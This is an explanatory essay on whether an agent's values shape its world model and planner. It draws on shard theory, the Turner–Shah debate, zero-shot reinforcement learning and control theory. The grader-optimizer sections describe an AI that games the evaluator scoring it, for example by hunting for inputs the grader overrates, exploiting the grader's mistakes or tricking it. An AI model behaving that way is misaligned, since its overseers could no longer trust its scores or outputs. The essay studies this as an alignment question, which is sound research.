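# Do an agent's values shape its world model and the plans it generates?

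## What would it mean for a planner to be independent of values?

Planning is choosing what to do by predicting the consequences. Writers in psychology, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) often describe an agent, meaning any person, animal or program that plans, as having three parts. A *world model* predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. A *plan generator* proposes plans or changes to a plan. An *evaluator* scores plans and predicted outcomes by the agent's *values*, meaning whatever in the agent makes it favour some outcomes or plans over others. The *planner* includes the plan generator and the search procedure that uses both the generator and the world model, but not the evaluator.

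Suppose a woman finds at eight in the morning that her train isn't running, and she has a meeting at nine. She thinks of taking a bus, taking a taxi, or ringing a colleague to start without her. She expects the bus to take seventy minutes, and the taxi to take thirty and cost forty pounds. She minds being late more than spending the money, so she calls the taxi. On the three-part picture, her values affected only the final choice, and a thriftier person with the same options and forecasts would have taken the bus. But her values may also have affected which options she thought of and what she expected from them. A thriftier person might have known of a faster bus from years of using it, or never have thought of a taxi, and her hurry might have made her underestimate how long the taxi would take.

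If an agent's values affect only its final choice among plans, an odd choice suggests odd values or bad information. If its values also affect which plans it generates, an odd choice may only mean that it never thought of a better plan. When its goals change, the first kind of agent may bring its full competence to the new goal, while the second may carry over blind spots from the old one.

Engineers describe machines in the same way. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design by LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In it, a world model predicts future states, an "actor" proposes sequences of actions, and a "cost" module expresses the agent's expected discomfort as a single number. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), an essay on how closely trained systems match this kind of design, describes its purest form, in which one could replace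 the world model, the planner or the reward function "without issue".

Three more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. A *reward* is the signal that reinforces a learning agent's behaviour, usually one number per step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. *Search* means trying out candidate plans in the world model and keeping or altering the ones that score well.

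Reward differs from values in that it acts on an agent during training, while values are part of what the training leaves behind. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose an agent that has earned reward for eating pizza can choose between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. If it reliably chooses the pizza, it is not pursuing reward, even though reward shaped it. Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, with no world model. According to the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern has argued with him that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Even if gwern is right, the two notions stay distinct, because showing that they coincide takes an argument about each kind of agent. In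 some planners they coincide by construction, because the programmer uses the reward function itself as the evaluator, so a new reward function is a new set of values.

### Three claims that come apart

Someone who calls a planner independent of values may mean any of the following.

- *Interchangeability*: one could replace the evaluator, leave the other parts as they are, and the agent would serve the new goal well.
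- *Independence of history*: the agent would have learned the same world model and plan generator if it had held other values or received other rewards.
- *Independence of the current goal*: when the agent comes to want something else, its predictions and proposals stay as they were until it learns something new.

An agent shows *dependence through history* if it fails independence of history, and *dependence on the current goal* if it fails independence of the current goal.

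A route planner that lets the driver enter a destination satisfies all three claims. Surveyors mapped the roads before anyone typed in an address, and they would have drawn the same map for a driver with other errands. At each junction, the program tries every road that leads out, and those roads and their driving times are the same whether the driver wants the airport or the hospital. The address changes the finished route only through the scoring. The device supplies the map and the search, so the driver only has to supply the destination. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on building AI systems in separate pieces, collects familiar cases like this, where an agent takes some of its features from one system and some from another.

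Now suppose a courier's only map is one she drew herself, along the roads she has driven. The map doesn't change when she gets a new address, so independence of the current goal holds. Independence of history fails, because a courier with different customers would have drawn a different map. Interchangeability fails for some destinations: she does as well as anyone on familiar streets, but across the river, where she has never had a customer, she may take a long detour or find no route at all. Turner argues that past values shape plan generators in the same way, since they also determine which plans an agent gets practice in thinking up.

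A hungry man thinks a bakery is two streets away when it is four. After lunch he would judge the distance correctly without having learned anything more about the streets, so his judgment is not independent of his current goal. It could still be independent of his history, if hunger had the same effect on everyone regardless of what they had valued and learned. His evaluator may also be interchangeable, meaning that if he wanted a haircut instead, he would find the barber as well as anyone else would.

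Dependence on the current goal isn't always a defect, either. LeCun's design includes a module called the configurator, which adjusts the world model to the task at hand, possibly by altering its parameters, so that the model simulates the relevant part of the world. A driver, for example, needs to predict what the cars around her will do, but doesn't need to know the position of every leaf on the trees. The predictions are meant to vary with the goal, in the hope that this helps the agent serve each new goal better. Meta AI left open how to train such a module, so this is a proposal rather than evidence that it works.

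If an agent would have learned the same things under any values, and changing its goal wouldn't change its predictions or proposals, then giving it a new evaluator makes it the same agent it would have been with that goal from the start. It therefore loses nothing by the change. The reverse doesn't follow, because an agent could lose nothing by the change even if its values had shaped what it learned. Two couriers' maps may be quite different but both show the road to the new address, and then either courier could take over the other's delivery.

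The two kinds of dependence require different tests. To test for dependence through history, we can give two agents with different pasts the same goal and compare their predictions and plans. To test for dependence on the current goal, we can change one agent's goal and compare its predictions and plans before and after, with no time to learn in between. In practice, the two kinds can affect each other. If an agent's current goal skews what it notices, for example, the goal will also change what the agent learns.

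Published statements about separation often concern only one of the claims. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) argues for interchangeability, saying that an agent first learns how its environment responds to actions and can then reuse that knowledge for other tasks by redefining the goal or the reward function. Yet it also describes the model's internal states as compact summaries that keep "task-relevant structure" and discard other detail, some of which the next task may need. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, write that the leading neural world models are generally task-dependent, with internal representations tied to the training task. They propose making the reward prediction depend only on a structured, symbolic part of the state, so that the model can take on any new reward function defined over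 the same symbols. This provides interchangeability only among goals that those symbols can express, which is less than the tutorial claims but may be enough for many uses.

*Orthogonality is expensive* treats separation as a matter of degree, with more separation requiring more resources. An agent with fully separate parts has to learn and keep information that is useless for its present goal, in case another goal needs it, and it has to plan afresh at each step. Storing ready-made responses takes far fewer resources, but a policy learned under one reward function may be very bad under another. The essay presents this as an argument against the *orthogonality thesis*, which it takes to be the view that goals and intelligence can be cleanly separated. Many people use that name for a weaker view, that for any goal there could exist some highly capable agent that pursues it. The weaker view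 could be true even if no agent had an evaluator that could be swapped for another.

*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, goes further, arguing that people's values, beliefs and rule for deciding do not exist independently at all. In its example, a colleague points out flaws in a man's idea for a new tool. The idea was never just a set of claims about the world, because the man also likes it as his own, and so he resists the evidence against it. A defender of the factored picture can call this noise in an otherwise factored process. Conjecture replies that humans have many biases, and that a model which needs a new correction for each one deserves suspicion. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is, and the essay grants that the factored picture works to some degree. The example also doesn't separate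 the two kinds of dependence. The man may be defending what he wants now, or he may have already been fond of the tool when he gathered his facts about it.

### How much a change of goal costs

Each of the three claims can hold to a greater or lesser degree. The courier's map may lack one lane or half the city, and the hungry man may be wrong by a few steps or by a mile. We need a measure of how much the dependence matters.

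Changing the goal that a planner serves while leaving the rest of the agent alone goes by the name of *retargeting*. Take an agent that has pursued one goal and retarget it to another. Then take a second agent that had the new goal all along and is otherwise comparable, with the same capacity and the same amount of experience. Score both by the new goal:

loss = (score of the agent that always had the goal) − (score of the retargeted agent)

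If the courier needs twenty-five minutes to reach an address across the river, and a courier who has always worked that side needs ten, the change of goal has added fifteen minutes. After a month on the new round, that delay may disappear. To detect the old goal's lingering effects, one therefore has to measure them before the agent has had time to learn.

Research on *zero-shot* reinforcement learning uses a measure close to this one. It aims to build an agent that learns about an environment without any task and then, on receiving a reward function, acts well with no further learning or planning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared such agents with one trained on the same recorded experience with the rewards for the task filled in. The best zero-shot method reached 85% of that agent's performance when the recordings were good. *On Zero-Shot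 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a figure of about 80% for the same line of work. A loss of 15 or 20% is modest for an agent that has only just received its task. But both kinds of agent learned from the same recordings, which came from programs built to explore, so the comparison leaves out the courier's problem of having gained one's experience on something else. These agents also do no planning when they receive the task, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to agents that do.

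One can also compare the agent with the best possible policy for the new goal instead of with another trained agent. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, do this for several methods and put a ceiling on the gap:

gap ≤ *C*₁ × inference error + *C*₂ × reward error + *C*₃ × approximation error

The *C*s are constants. Inference error arises when the agent can't search everything it has learned for the policy that suits the new reward. Reward error arises when the agent's internal code for goals can't express the new one exactly, as when the courier's map shows distances and her passenger asks for the prettiest road. Approximation error comes from limited data and capacity. In a grid world of 104 positions, small enough to compute every term, the methods had comparable total error but from different sources. This breakdown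 helps explain why a retargeted agent does badly. But the gap from the best possible policy overstates how much the agent depends on its values, because it also counts failings the agent would have had if it had pursued the new goal from the beginning.

The choice of comparison can change how we interpret a result. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, tested something very like the courier's map on trained networks. They trained world models on recordings of experts doing one task, then used the same models to plan for other tasks under the same physics. In one pair, the old task was to push a block to a target position and the new one was to move about while avoiding the block. Each position and action in the new task was within the range of the training data, but the combinations were rare because the experts had mostly been heading for the block. A model that worked from images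 did poorly at the new task. When models used exact positions instead of images, planning performance held steady or improved on new tasks that needed only free movement, but got worse on those that involved handling objects.

Nam and colleagues, however, compare performance on each new task with performance on the old one, not with that of a model trained on the new task. Moving freely may be easier than pushing a block, so a better score could hide a real loss. Some of the handling tasks may be harder for any model, so the drop could overstate the harm done by training for the old goal. The prediction errors are harder to explain this way, since on the handling tasks they often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand even with exact positions. Measuring how much of that growth the old goal caused would still require a model trained on the new task.

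The loss also misses some cases in which an agent's current goal distorts its predictions. Suppose the man who misjudges the distance to the bakery has only just begun to want food. If a man who has wanted food all morning makes the same mistake, the loss is zero, even though hunger has distorted both men's predictions. The loss reveals dependence on the current goal only if that dependence affects the retargeted agent more than the other one. To detect it in this case, we would have to ask the man for the distance before he gets hungry and again when he is hungry.

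## Why might two agents with different values have different planners?

In 2022, Turner and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, argued online about whether an agent with different values would plan differently. Turner thought it would, because an agent's past values shape the part of it that thinks of plans. His argument draws on *shard theory*, an account of human values he had developed with Quintin Pope.

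In shard theory, a person's values consist of *shards*. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, and it becomes active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example of how a shard forms. A friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the thought of telling a joke. The person then becomes more likely to have such thoughts in similar situations.

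Turner describes a liking for sweets as thousands of small rules that build up in this way. One rule might make someone reach for any sweets he sees. Another might make getting sweets a subgoal when he is hungry and his current plan would bring some within reach. He would still like sweets if he lost a few of these rules. The second rule affects his planning before he has a finished plan to judge, so shards don't belong entirely to the evaluator in the three-part picture.

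### Valuing diamonds and valuing a verdict

Turner and Shah discussed two agents, one that values diamonds and one that values a high score from a *grader*, a procedure that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. Turner calls the second agent a *grader-optimizer*.

He explains the difference with a story about a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. At first, he does his homework in either case. But if he cares about her judgment, then as he gets cleverer he learns where it goes wrong. Say she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates a plan more highly if it takes her son near him. The boy then works a little less and spends more time around the gym teacher. If he became clever enough, he might work out that she would give a meaningless scribble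 on a blackboard a rating of ten million, when she gives a good plan eight or nine. A boy who cared about working hard would have no reason to look for that scribble.

An agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun wants to have fun rather than to get a high rating. But Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of a grader-optimizer, and Shah said that without one he couldn't tell which step of Turner's argument he disagreed with.

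### One planner or two?

Turner sketched in a few lines of code how an agent that values diamonds might plan:

1. Start with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. Predict its consequences and score them by the number of diamonds.
2. Draw five possible changes to the current plan from the world model.
3. Take each change in turn, predict the consequences of the changed plan, and score them. As soon as a changed plan scores higher than the current one, keep it and go back to step 2.
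4. If none of the changes raises the score, carry out the plan.

In step 3, the published code predicts the consequences of the old plan, which is evidently a mistake. Turner called the sketch preliminary and thought it left a lot out. The world model supplies both the predictions and the proposed changes, so it is also the plan generator. The agent's values affect planning only through the score.

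Shah replied that this looked like an ordinary planner, and that one could turn it into a grader-optimizer by changing only the score. The agent would score plans by the grader's predicted output instead of the number of diamonds in the predicted outcome. The search would push no harder for high scores than before, because nothing else would change. Whether the agent settled on a plan that tricked the grader would depend on how well the world model or the grader could detect the trick. Turner had at first said that he would change the score. He then added that the proposed changes would be different too, and later apologised to Shah for his first answer.

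In his fuller answer, Turner compared an animal-welfare activist with a businessman. The activist judges plans by how happy the animals will be, and the businessman by how well his firm will do. But they also think of different plans. Turner argued that because they have cared about different things, they have collected different data, which has refined their predicting and planning in different ways. Likewise, a grader-optimizer would have been reinforced for getting high scores from its grader, so it might readily think of studying how the grader works. An agent that valued diamonds might fool itself by accident, but nothing in its past would have trained it to look for ways to do so. Turner granted that the plan generator and the evaluator are separate in theory, but denied that they are in practice.

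Shah asked what happens if we change one part of a finished agent, while Turner compared two agents with different histories, so both can be right. Shah's altered agent would want high scores from the grader but would still have the planning habits of an agent that had pursued diamonds. It might therefore score lower than an agent that had always been a grader-optimizer, and that difference would be the loss from retargeting. Turner's argument is that an agent's values affect its planning through its history. It doesn't imply that an agent's proposals would change as soon as its goal did.

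### Testing the premises

We can set out Turner's answer as an argument with three premises:

1. An agent's values guide what it does and what it attends to.
2. What it does and attends to determines which data it learns from and which of its thoughts and actions get reinforced.
3. The data and the reinforcement refine its predictive and planning machinery.

If all three are true, agents that have held different values will tend to have different planners.

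The first premise is nearly true by definition in shard theory, because a value is an influence on decisions, including decisions about what to think about. But an agent's values can only guide its learning if it has some choice about what it learns. Turner proposes building an AI that values diamonds by taking a model that has already been through general training and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. By then, the model would have learned a great deal from data that other people chose. If we rewarded one copy of the model for diamonds and another for rubies, they would start with the same knowledge and might keep most of it. The agents that Touati and colleagues tested also didn't choose their data, since they all learned from recordings made by exploration programs.

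Even when agents choose their own data, different values may not lead to very different choices. Turner describes two students, one who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning. The first practises test-taking tricks, and the second forgets some quizzes because she is reading physics books that aren't on the syllabus. But both study, and both probably get good grades and learn a lot. The activist and the businessman may overlap as well, since both have to raise money, read accounts and persuade strangers. Experiments on selective experience can show how much an agent's pursuits affect what it learns.

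The second premise also combines two ways that values could affect planning. The activist and the businessman differ because they collected different data. The grader-optimizer differs from the agent that values diamonds mainly because its training reinforced different thoughts. Giving two agents the same experiences would rule out the first effect but not the second, because one agent's reward might strengthen a thought that the other's would not.

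Nobody doubts the third premise, that learning changes an agent, but Turner's argument also requires those changes to affect which plans the agent finds. They might not if the agent searches widely or generalises well. In a related discussion, a commenter imagined an agent trained with rewards for earning money, whose evaluator scored counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. The commenter argued that if the agent could think of opening a printing shop, it could also think of printing banknotes, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. Another commenter replied that the agent would be able to think of this but wouldn't be inclined to, because training had strengthened only the kinds of thinking that led to honest pay.

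The second commenter gave an analogy with pictures. Suppose we draw ten thousand images from a program that generates natural-looking pictures, and keep the five that a face-recognition program scores highest. The commenter bet that all five would be faces, because the generator would hardly ever produce an image built to fool the face-recognition program, even though such an image could score higher. This makes it plausible that a plan generator's training can restrict which plans an evaluator can choose from. But Turner's planner changes a plan repeatedly, keeping each change that raises the score, so it may end up with a plan that its generator would hardly ever have proposed all at once. The more rounds of this it can run, the less its generator's original tendencies may matter.

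The activist and the businessman are also a poor test of the conclusion, because they probably differ in schooling, friends and temperament as well as in values. Any of these could have affected both what they care about and which plans they think of. A better test would be to follow a businessman who becomes an activist. If Turner is right, the businessman should at first think of the kinds of plans businessmen make, such as buying a farm or launching a meat substitute, and activists' plans should come to him more easily as he gains experience.

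A convert like this is also a difficult case for shard theory's account of where values come from. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. It finds that the theory fits well with conditioning, in which a person learns to respond to particular situations, but doesn't address top-down influences that may make the learning of values less local. For example, if the businessman changed his mind because of a book about farming, he may have acquired the activist's values without most of the activist's experience. His values and his planner would then have come from different experiences, so knowing his current values would be less help in predicting which plans he will think of.

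### Does the difference make an agent safer?

Shah agreed that different histories of reinforcement would produce different planners, but he didn't see why it mattered. Turner was arguing that it is safer to build an agent that values diamonds than a grader-optimizer. Shah replied that if the safety comes from the agent's history, Turner has to explain which events get reinforced and how they come about. Turner had instead compared two finished designs without discussing their histories.

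Shah asked earlier how the mother in Turner's story manages to give her son the right value. She might instead raise a boy who values doing challenging things that take hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. This boy isn't trying to fool anyone, but he still doesn't do what his mother wanted. Turner's proposal to reward a model for collecting diamonds is a partial answer, though he acknowledged that it leaves real questions open, including how to make sure the model learns to value diamonds and not something else that usually comes with them.

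Training could also shape the plan generator in ways that make an agent less safe. The commenter who raised the counterfeit notes gave another example, in which an evaluator overrates blue diamonds. If the evaluator's scores also train the part of the agent that proposes actions, the agent will be reinforced more for finding blue diamonds than for finding others. When it later comes across a bucket of blue paint, it thinks of painting its diamonds. In this case, the generator does depend on the agent's values, as Turner claims, but it has also learned the evaluator's mistakes.

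So Shah's rejoinder is a good one about safety. But it leaves the claim about planners standing, since he accepted it.

### Choosing what to think about next

Turner also claims that an agent's current values affect which plans it considers if the agent is *reflective*, meaning it can predict the effects of its own thinking. Suppose an agent that values diamonds could spend the next hour improving its methods for making them, or imagining a hostile superintelligence that would try to persuade it to accept a terrible plan. It predicts that imagining the superintelligence would lead to fewer diamonds, so it doesn't do so. Turner argues that the agent therefore avoids many of the plans that would fool its own evaluator, whereas a grader-optimizer has a reason to seek them out.

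Turner said that he didn't yet have satisfying code for a reflective agent. He meant the agent in his preliminary sketch to predict the consequences of its plans reflectively, but the code doesn't specify how it would predict the effects of its own thinking. Even without reflection, an agent's values affect its later proposals, because each round starts from the plan that won the last one. An agent that values diamonds and an agent that values rubies may have identical plan generators and get the same five suggestions at first, but quite different ones by the third round. A reflective agent may work in much the same way, with its evaluator scoring possible next thoughts as well as plans. Its proposals would then change with its goal, but we could still replace the evaluator without changing the generator.

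Reflection may not give as much protection as Turner hopes. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many plans tends to pick one that it has overrated, and the problem gets worse as it considers more plans. Turner himself worries that a more intelligent agent would in effect consider more plans. He answers that the agent wouldn't want to become intelligent in a way that made it deceive itself. But that preference only helps if the agent can tell in advance which lines of thought are dangerous. A limited agent has to skip most possible plans to save time, and the ones it skips may not be the misleading ones.

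An agent's predictions about itself may also be wrong. One of Turner's correspondents suggested that the boy who values hard work might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that the boy could make a mistake like this. He claims only that the boy isn't looking for such mistakes, not that the boy will avoid them.

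Turner's most detailed story about reflection is also in tension with his argument about history. He imagines the same boy on his first day at school after his mother has implanted the desire to work hard. The boy's friends start talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays with them he will daydream about it in his maths class. So he asks another boy about a homework problem and starts to walk away. The boy has been goofing off until now and has only just acquired this desire, yet he uses "general-purpose planning machinery" to come up with a good plan almost at once. If people have such machinery, they can use it to pursue a new value without years of practice, and their past values matter less to how well they plan. Turner presents the story as speculation, so it isn't evidence that people do plan like this. Researchers can, however, test whether a trained network contains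 a general-purpose search that works for a new goal.

Even when an agent doesn't reflect on its values, they could also affect which plans come to mind. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes a model of the brain in which the world model generates thoughts, and a signal called *valence* marks each thought as appealing or unappealing. The brain tends to keep the appealing thoughts and discard the others. Someone who wants to open a coconut likes the thought of the open coconut, so he keeps it in mind and keeps looking for a way to open it. If he is looking for reasons why his own invention might fail, the thought of failure is unpleasant, so he is likely to give up sooner. Byrnes makes an exception for anxiety, which can hold a person's attention on unpleasant thoughts. For example, a parent whose child is late home may think of one disaster after another.

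### Two learning signals

Byrnes thinks that values mostly don't affect how the world model learns, at least directly, and none of the above shows that they do. In his account, the brain learns from two signals. The world model constantly predicts the next sensory input and changes when its predictions are wrong, while reward trains the part of the brain that makes decisions. If a man opens his wallet and finds it empty, his world model changes to match, however much he wanted it to be full of cash.

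Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami, in *Where learning paths meet*, a 2026 review of research on learning, draw a similar distinction. They contrast the errors that drive learning from reward with the errors that refine an internal model of the world:

reward prediction error = reward received − reward expected

state prediction error = the difference between what happened and what the model predicted would happen

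The second error doesn't include reward. If only this error trained the world model, two agents that started out the same and had the same experiences would learn the same world model, even if only one of them found those experiences rewarding. Reinforcement could still give them different values and planning habits, but it wouldn't directly affect their predictions.

Shard theory is compatible with this. According to CHAI, its starting points include reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input. In Turner's story about the first day at school, the boy recognises his friends because of what he has learned through prediction, and his new desire to work hard doesn't affect this. So when Turner writes that different values lead to different predictive machinery, the difference must come mainly from the data. But this account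 covers only brains, and programmers can design machines to learn in other ways. Tamassia and colleagues observed that the leading neural world models are generally tied to the task they were trained on.

Byrnes agrees that there is a "loophole" in the separation he describes. Prediction error may train the world model, but a person's desires affect where he goes, what he reads and whom he talks to, and so which predictions he gets to test. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world model will then learn from the stories as usual, and he will sincerely believe what he wanted to believe.

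Byrnes thinks that two people who have read the same stories about socialists might still picture them differently, because the brain also treats valence as a kind of sensation and uses it, along with sights and sounds, to sort things into categories. In one of his examples, a person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is more inclined to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Someone who knows the same facts but feels differently about Scientology could put it in a different category.

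## When can prediction and evaluation be kept apart at no cost?

Someone who decides that Scientology isn't really a religion because he dislikes it has let a feeling into a judgment that he could have made without it. *Expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, describes an agent that never does this. The agent has a probability for each outcome that an action might have, and a *utility*, a number for how much it values that outcome. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

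expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

Suppose a courier can cross the river by a tunnel, which takes 20 minutes, or by a drawbridge, which takes 10 minutes if it is down and 50 if it is up. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it is down. She wants only to minimize her average travel time, so she chooses the bridge, which takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 minutes on average. A second courier makes the same forecast but is carrying ice cream, which will melt if she takes more than half an hour. She counts that loss as another 50 minutes, so for her the bridge is equivalent to an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 minutes, and she takes the tunnel. Either courier could use the other's forecast without choosing a worse route.

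The forecast must cover everything that either courier cares about. The formula also takes the probabilities as given. If being in a hurry were the first courier's only reason for thinking the bridge was down, she could still put her 80% into the formula. So the theory shows that an agent can keep its probabilities and utilities separate, but not that real agents do. Whether an observer could work out both from the agent's choices is a further question.

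### What an agent needs to remember

The courier may have to revise her forecast as she goes along. In a *partially observed decision problem*, a hidden state changes from step to step, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent receives observations that give it some information about the state, and at each step it pays a cost that depends on the state and the action. Its *belief state* is its probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has observed and done. After each action and observation, it updates the belief state in two stages:

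1. It works out how probable each new state is, given its old belief state and its action.
2. It multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

The courier can update her beliefs about the bridge without considering how bad any outcome would be. Suppose she starts the day thinking that the bridge is as likely to be up as down. The radio, which is right 80% of the time, reports that it is down, so her probability that it is down rises to 80%. While she stops for coffee, there is a 10% chance that the bridge changes position, so her probability falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

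How bad each outcome would be for her determines what she does with the result. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) explains that finding the best policy amounts to dividing the possible belief states into regions, with one best action in each. The courier who is only saving time should take the bridge if her probability that it is down is above 75%. After her coffee, her probability is below that, so she should take the tunnel. The courier with the ice cream should take the bridge only if her probability is above 89%.

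The courier needs to remember only the belief state. As Kim (2026) explains in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, two histories that lead to the same belief state also lead to the same probabilities for future states, observations and costs under any given sequence of actions. The courier can therefore forget the radio report and the coffee, keep the 74%, and choose just as well. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) traces the use of belief states to the engineer Karl Johan Åström's work in 1965.

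An agent can use the same belief state for any reward or penalty defined on the states and actions, provided that it knows the true probabilities and wants the best expected total. If the courier unloads the ice cream, she has to work out a new threshold, but her 74% estimate doesn't change. The world model therefore satisfies both interchangeability and independence of the current goal. Independence of history can still fail, because the courier has more reason to gather evidence by ringing the bridge-keeper when she is carrying ice cream. Kim also shows that an agent may need to remember its own past actions, though not its reasons for them, to interpret its observations.

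### Steering by an estimate

For some systems, an agent can act on a single best estimate of the state and ignore the rest of its belief state. In *linear-quadratic-Gaussian control*, the next state and the sensor readings are linear functions of the present state and the agent's action, plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and costs rise with the squares of the error and the effort. The *separation theorem* shows that the best controller for such a system consists of two parts that engineers can design independently. A *Kalman filter* estimates the state, and its design depends on the sensors and the noise but not on the costs. A *gain* then converts this estimate into an action. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that engineers can calculate the gain as if they knew the state exactly.

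Suppose a pilot's boat is *x* metres to the right of the middle of a channel. Before she looks at her instrument, her belief about *x* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). The instrument reads 2, and its noise also has variance 1. For Gaussian beliefs, Bayes' rule weights each source of information by one divided by its variance. The weights are equal here, so her new estimate is 1, halfway between 0 and 2. Its variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

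She can now move the boat by *u* metres, with negative numbers meaning left. The cost is

(*x* + *u*)² + *r*·*u*²

where *r* is the price of fuel. On average, (*x* + *u*)² equals (1 + *u*)² + 0.5, so she should minimise

(1 + *u*)² + 0.5 + *r*·*u*²

The 0.5 comes from her uncertainty, and no move can reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 + *u*) + 2*ru* = 0, so

*u* = −1/(1 + *r*)

The pilot moves the boat a full metre to the left if fuel is free (*r* = 0), and half a metre if *r* = 1. Her estimate is the same in both cases, and in each she does exactly what she would do if she were certain that the boat was one metre off. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*.

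Over several steps, the theorem also requires that the pilot's moves don't affect how much she learns. If she takes another reading after moving, she can subtract the move, because she knows how far she went, and learn as much about where she started as if she had stayed still. The variance of her estimate falls to 1/3 whatever she pays for fuel. If both pilots face the same noise, their estimates will be wrong by the same amount at every step, even though they have made different moves.

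Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) write in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* that early proofs often assumed this without argument. The assumption is safe when the controller acts in separate steps, as the pilot does. In continuous time, a controller that responds nonlinearly to its readings makes later readings non-Gaussian, and a proof has to show that the controller gains no extra information this way. Georgiou and Lindquist prove the theorem for controllers whose feedback loop has exactly one outcome for every possible course of the noise, and extend it to noise with sudden jumps.

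The Gaussian belief matters less than the other two conditions, the linear system and the quadratic cost. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) attributes the separation to those two. The pilot's calculation shows why, since the average of (*x* + *u*)² depends only on the mean and variance of her belief, whatever its shape. A Gaussian belief mainly makes the mean easier to calculate.

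With a different loss function, the mean may not be enough. If there are rocks three metres to the right, the pilot needs to know the chance that she is that far over, and two beliefs with the same mean may give very different chances. She can still form her belief without thinking about the rocks. But if she summarises it as one number, the best number depends on what she will use it for.

### Risk-sensitive costs

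So far the pilot has cared only about the average cost. A cautious pilot might instead minimise the average of

exp(*θ* × cost / 2)

where exp is the exponential function and *θ* is a *risk parameter*. If *θ* is positive, one very large cost can outweigh many small ones.

Let *r* = 1 and *θ* = 1. The pilot's belief still has mean 1 and variance 0.5, so the probability density at each position *x* is proportional to exp(−(*x* − 1)²). To find the average, we multiply this density by exp(½(*x* + *u*)² + ½*u*²) and add up over all positions. The exponent of the product is

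−(*x* − 1)² + ½(*x* + *u*)² + ½*u*²

and we can rearrange it as

−½(*x* − 2 − *u*)² + (1 + *u*)² + ½*u*²

The first term describes a bell curve centred on 2 + *u*. The area under that curve is the same for every *u*, so the pilot only has to minimise (1 + *u*)² + ½*u*². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 + *u*) + *u* = 0, so *u* = −2/3.

A risk-neutral pilot with the same fuel costs moves half a metre. She would move two-thirds of a metre, as the cautious pilot does, only if her estimate were 4/3, so the cautious pilot acts as if the boat were 4/3 metres off. The bell curve in the calculation is also centred there, since 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), a set of lecture notes based on the work of the mathematician Peter Whittle, compares this kind of caution to playing against a "phantom other". In the pilot's case, this opponent would choose the boat's position to make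 her costs high, but would be penalised for choosing an unlikely one.

The pilot's Bayesian belief about the boat's position still has mean 1 and variance 0.5, so if a passenger asked for her best estimate, she should say one metre. The figure of 4/3 depends on the price of fuel as well as on the evidence. If fuel were free, the same cautious pilot would move exactly one metre, as if her estimate were 1. Certainty equivalence in its simple form fails here, but probability and utility are still separate factors because the exponential belongs to her utility function. A risk-neutral pilot could therefore use her belief unchanged.

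Other values of *θ* change the action in the same way. A risk-seeking pilot with *θ* = −1 would move only 0.4 metres, as if the boat were 0.8 metres off. When *θ* reaches 2, the average is infinite for every move, so the pilot has no basis for choosing. Whittle calls such extreme caution "neurotic breakdown".

When the pilot has several moves to make, her filter can depend on her costs. Under the ordinary criterion, she can ignore past costs because they add the same amount to every option. Under the exponential criterion, past costs multiply future ones, since exp(*a* + *b*) = exp(*a*) × exp(*b*). This affects her choice if she doesn't know what her past costs were.

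Suppose the boat is equally likely to be in the shallows or in deep water. If it is in the shallows, it has already suffered damage that she can't see, at a cost of 2. With *θ* = 1, this damage multiplies the weight she should give the shallows by exp(2/2), or about 2.7. She should therefore choose her next move as if the chance of being in the shallows were 2.7/3.7, or 73%. A controller can conveniently carry this number forward and update it with each new reading, but it combines the probability of being in the shallows with the cost of the damage already done there.

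In *Information States in Control Theory*, James (2012) derives the general equation for updating such a quantity. The cost function appears in the equation, and James concludes that estimation is no longer separate from control.

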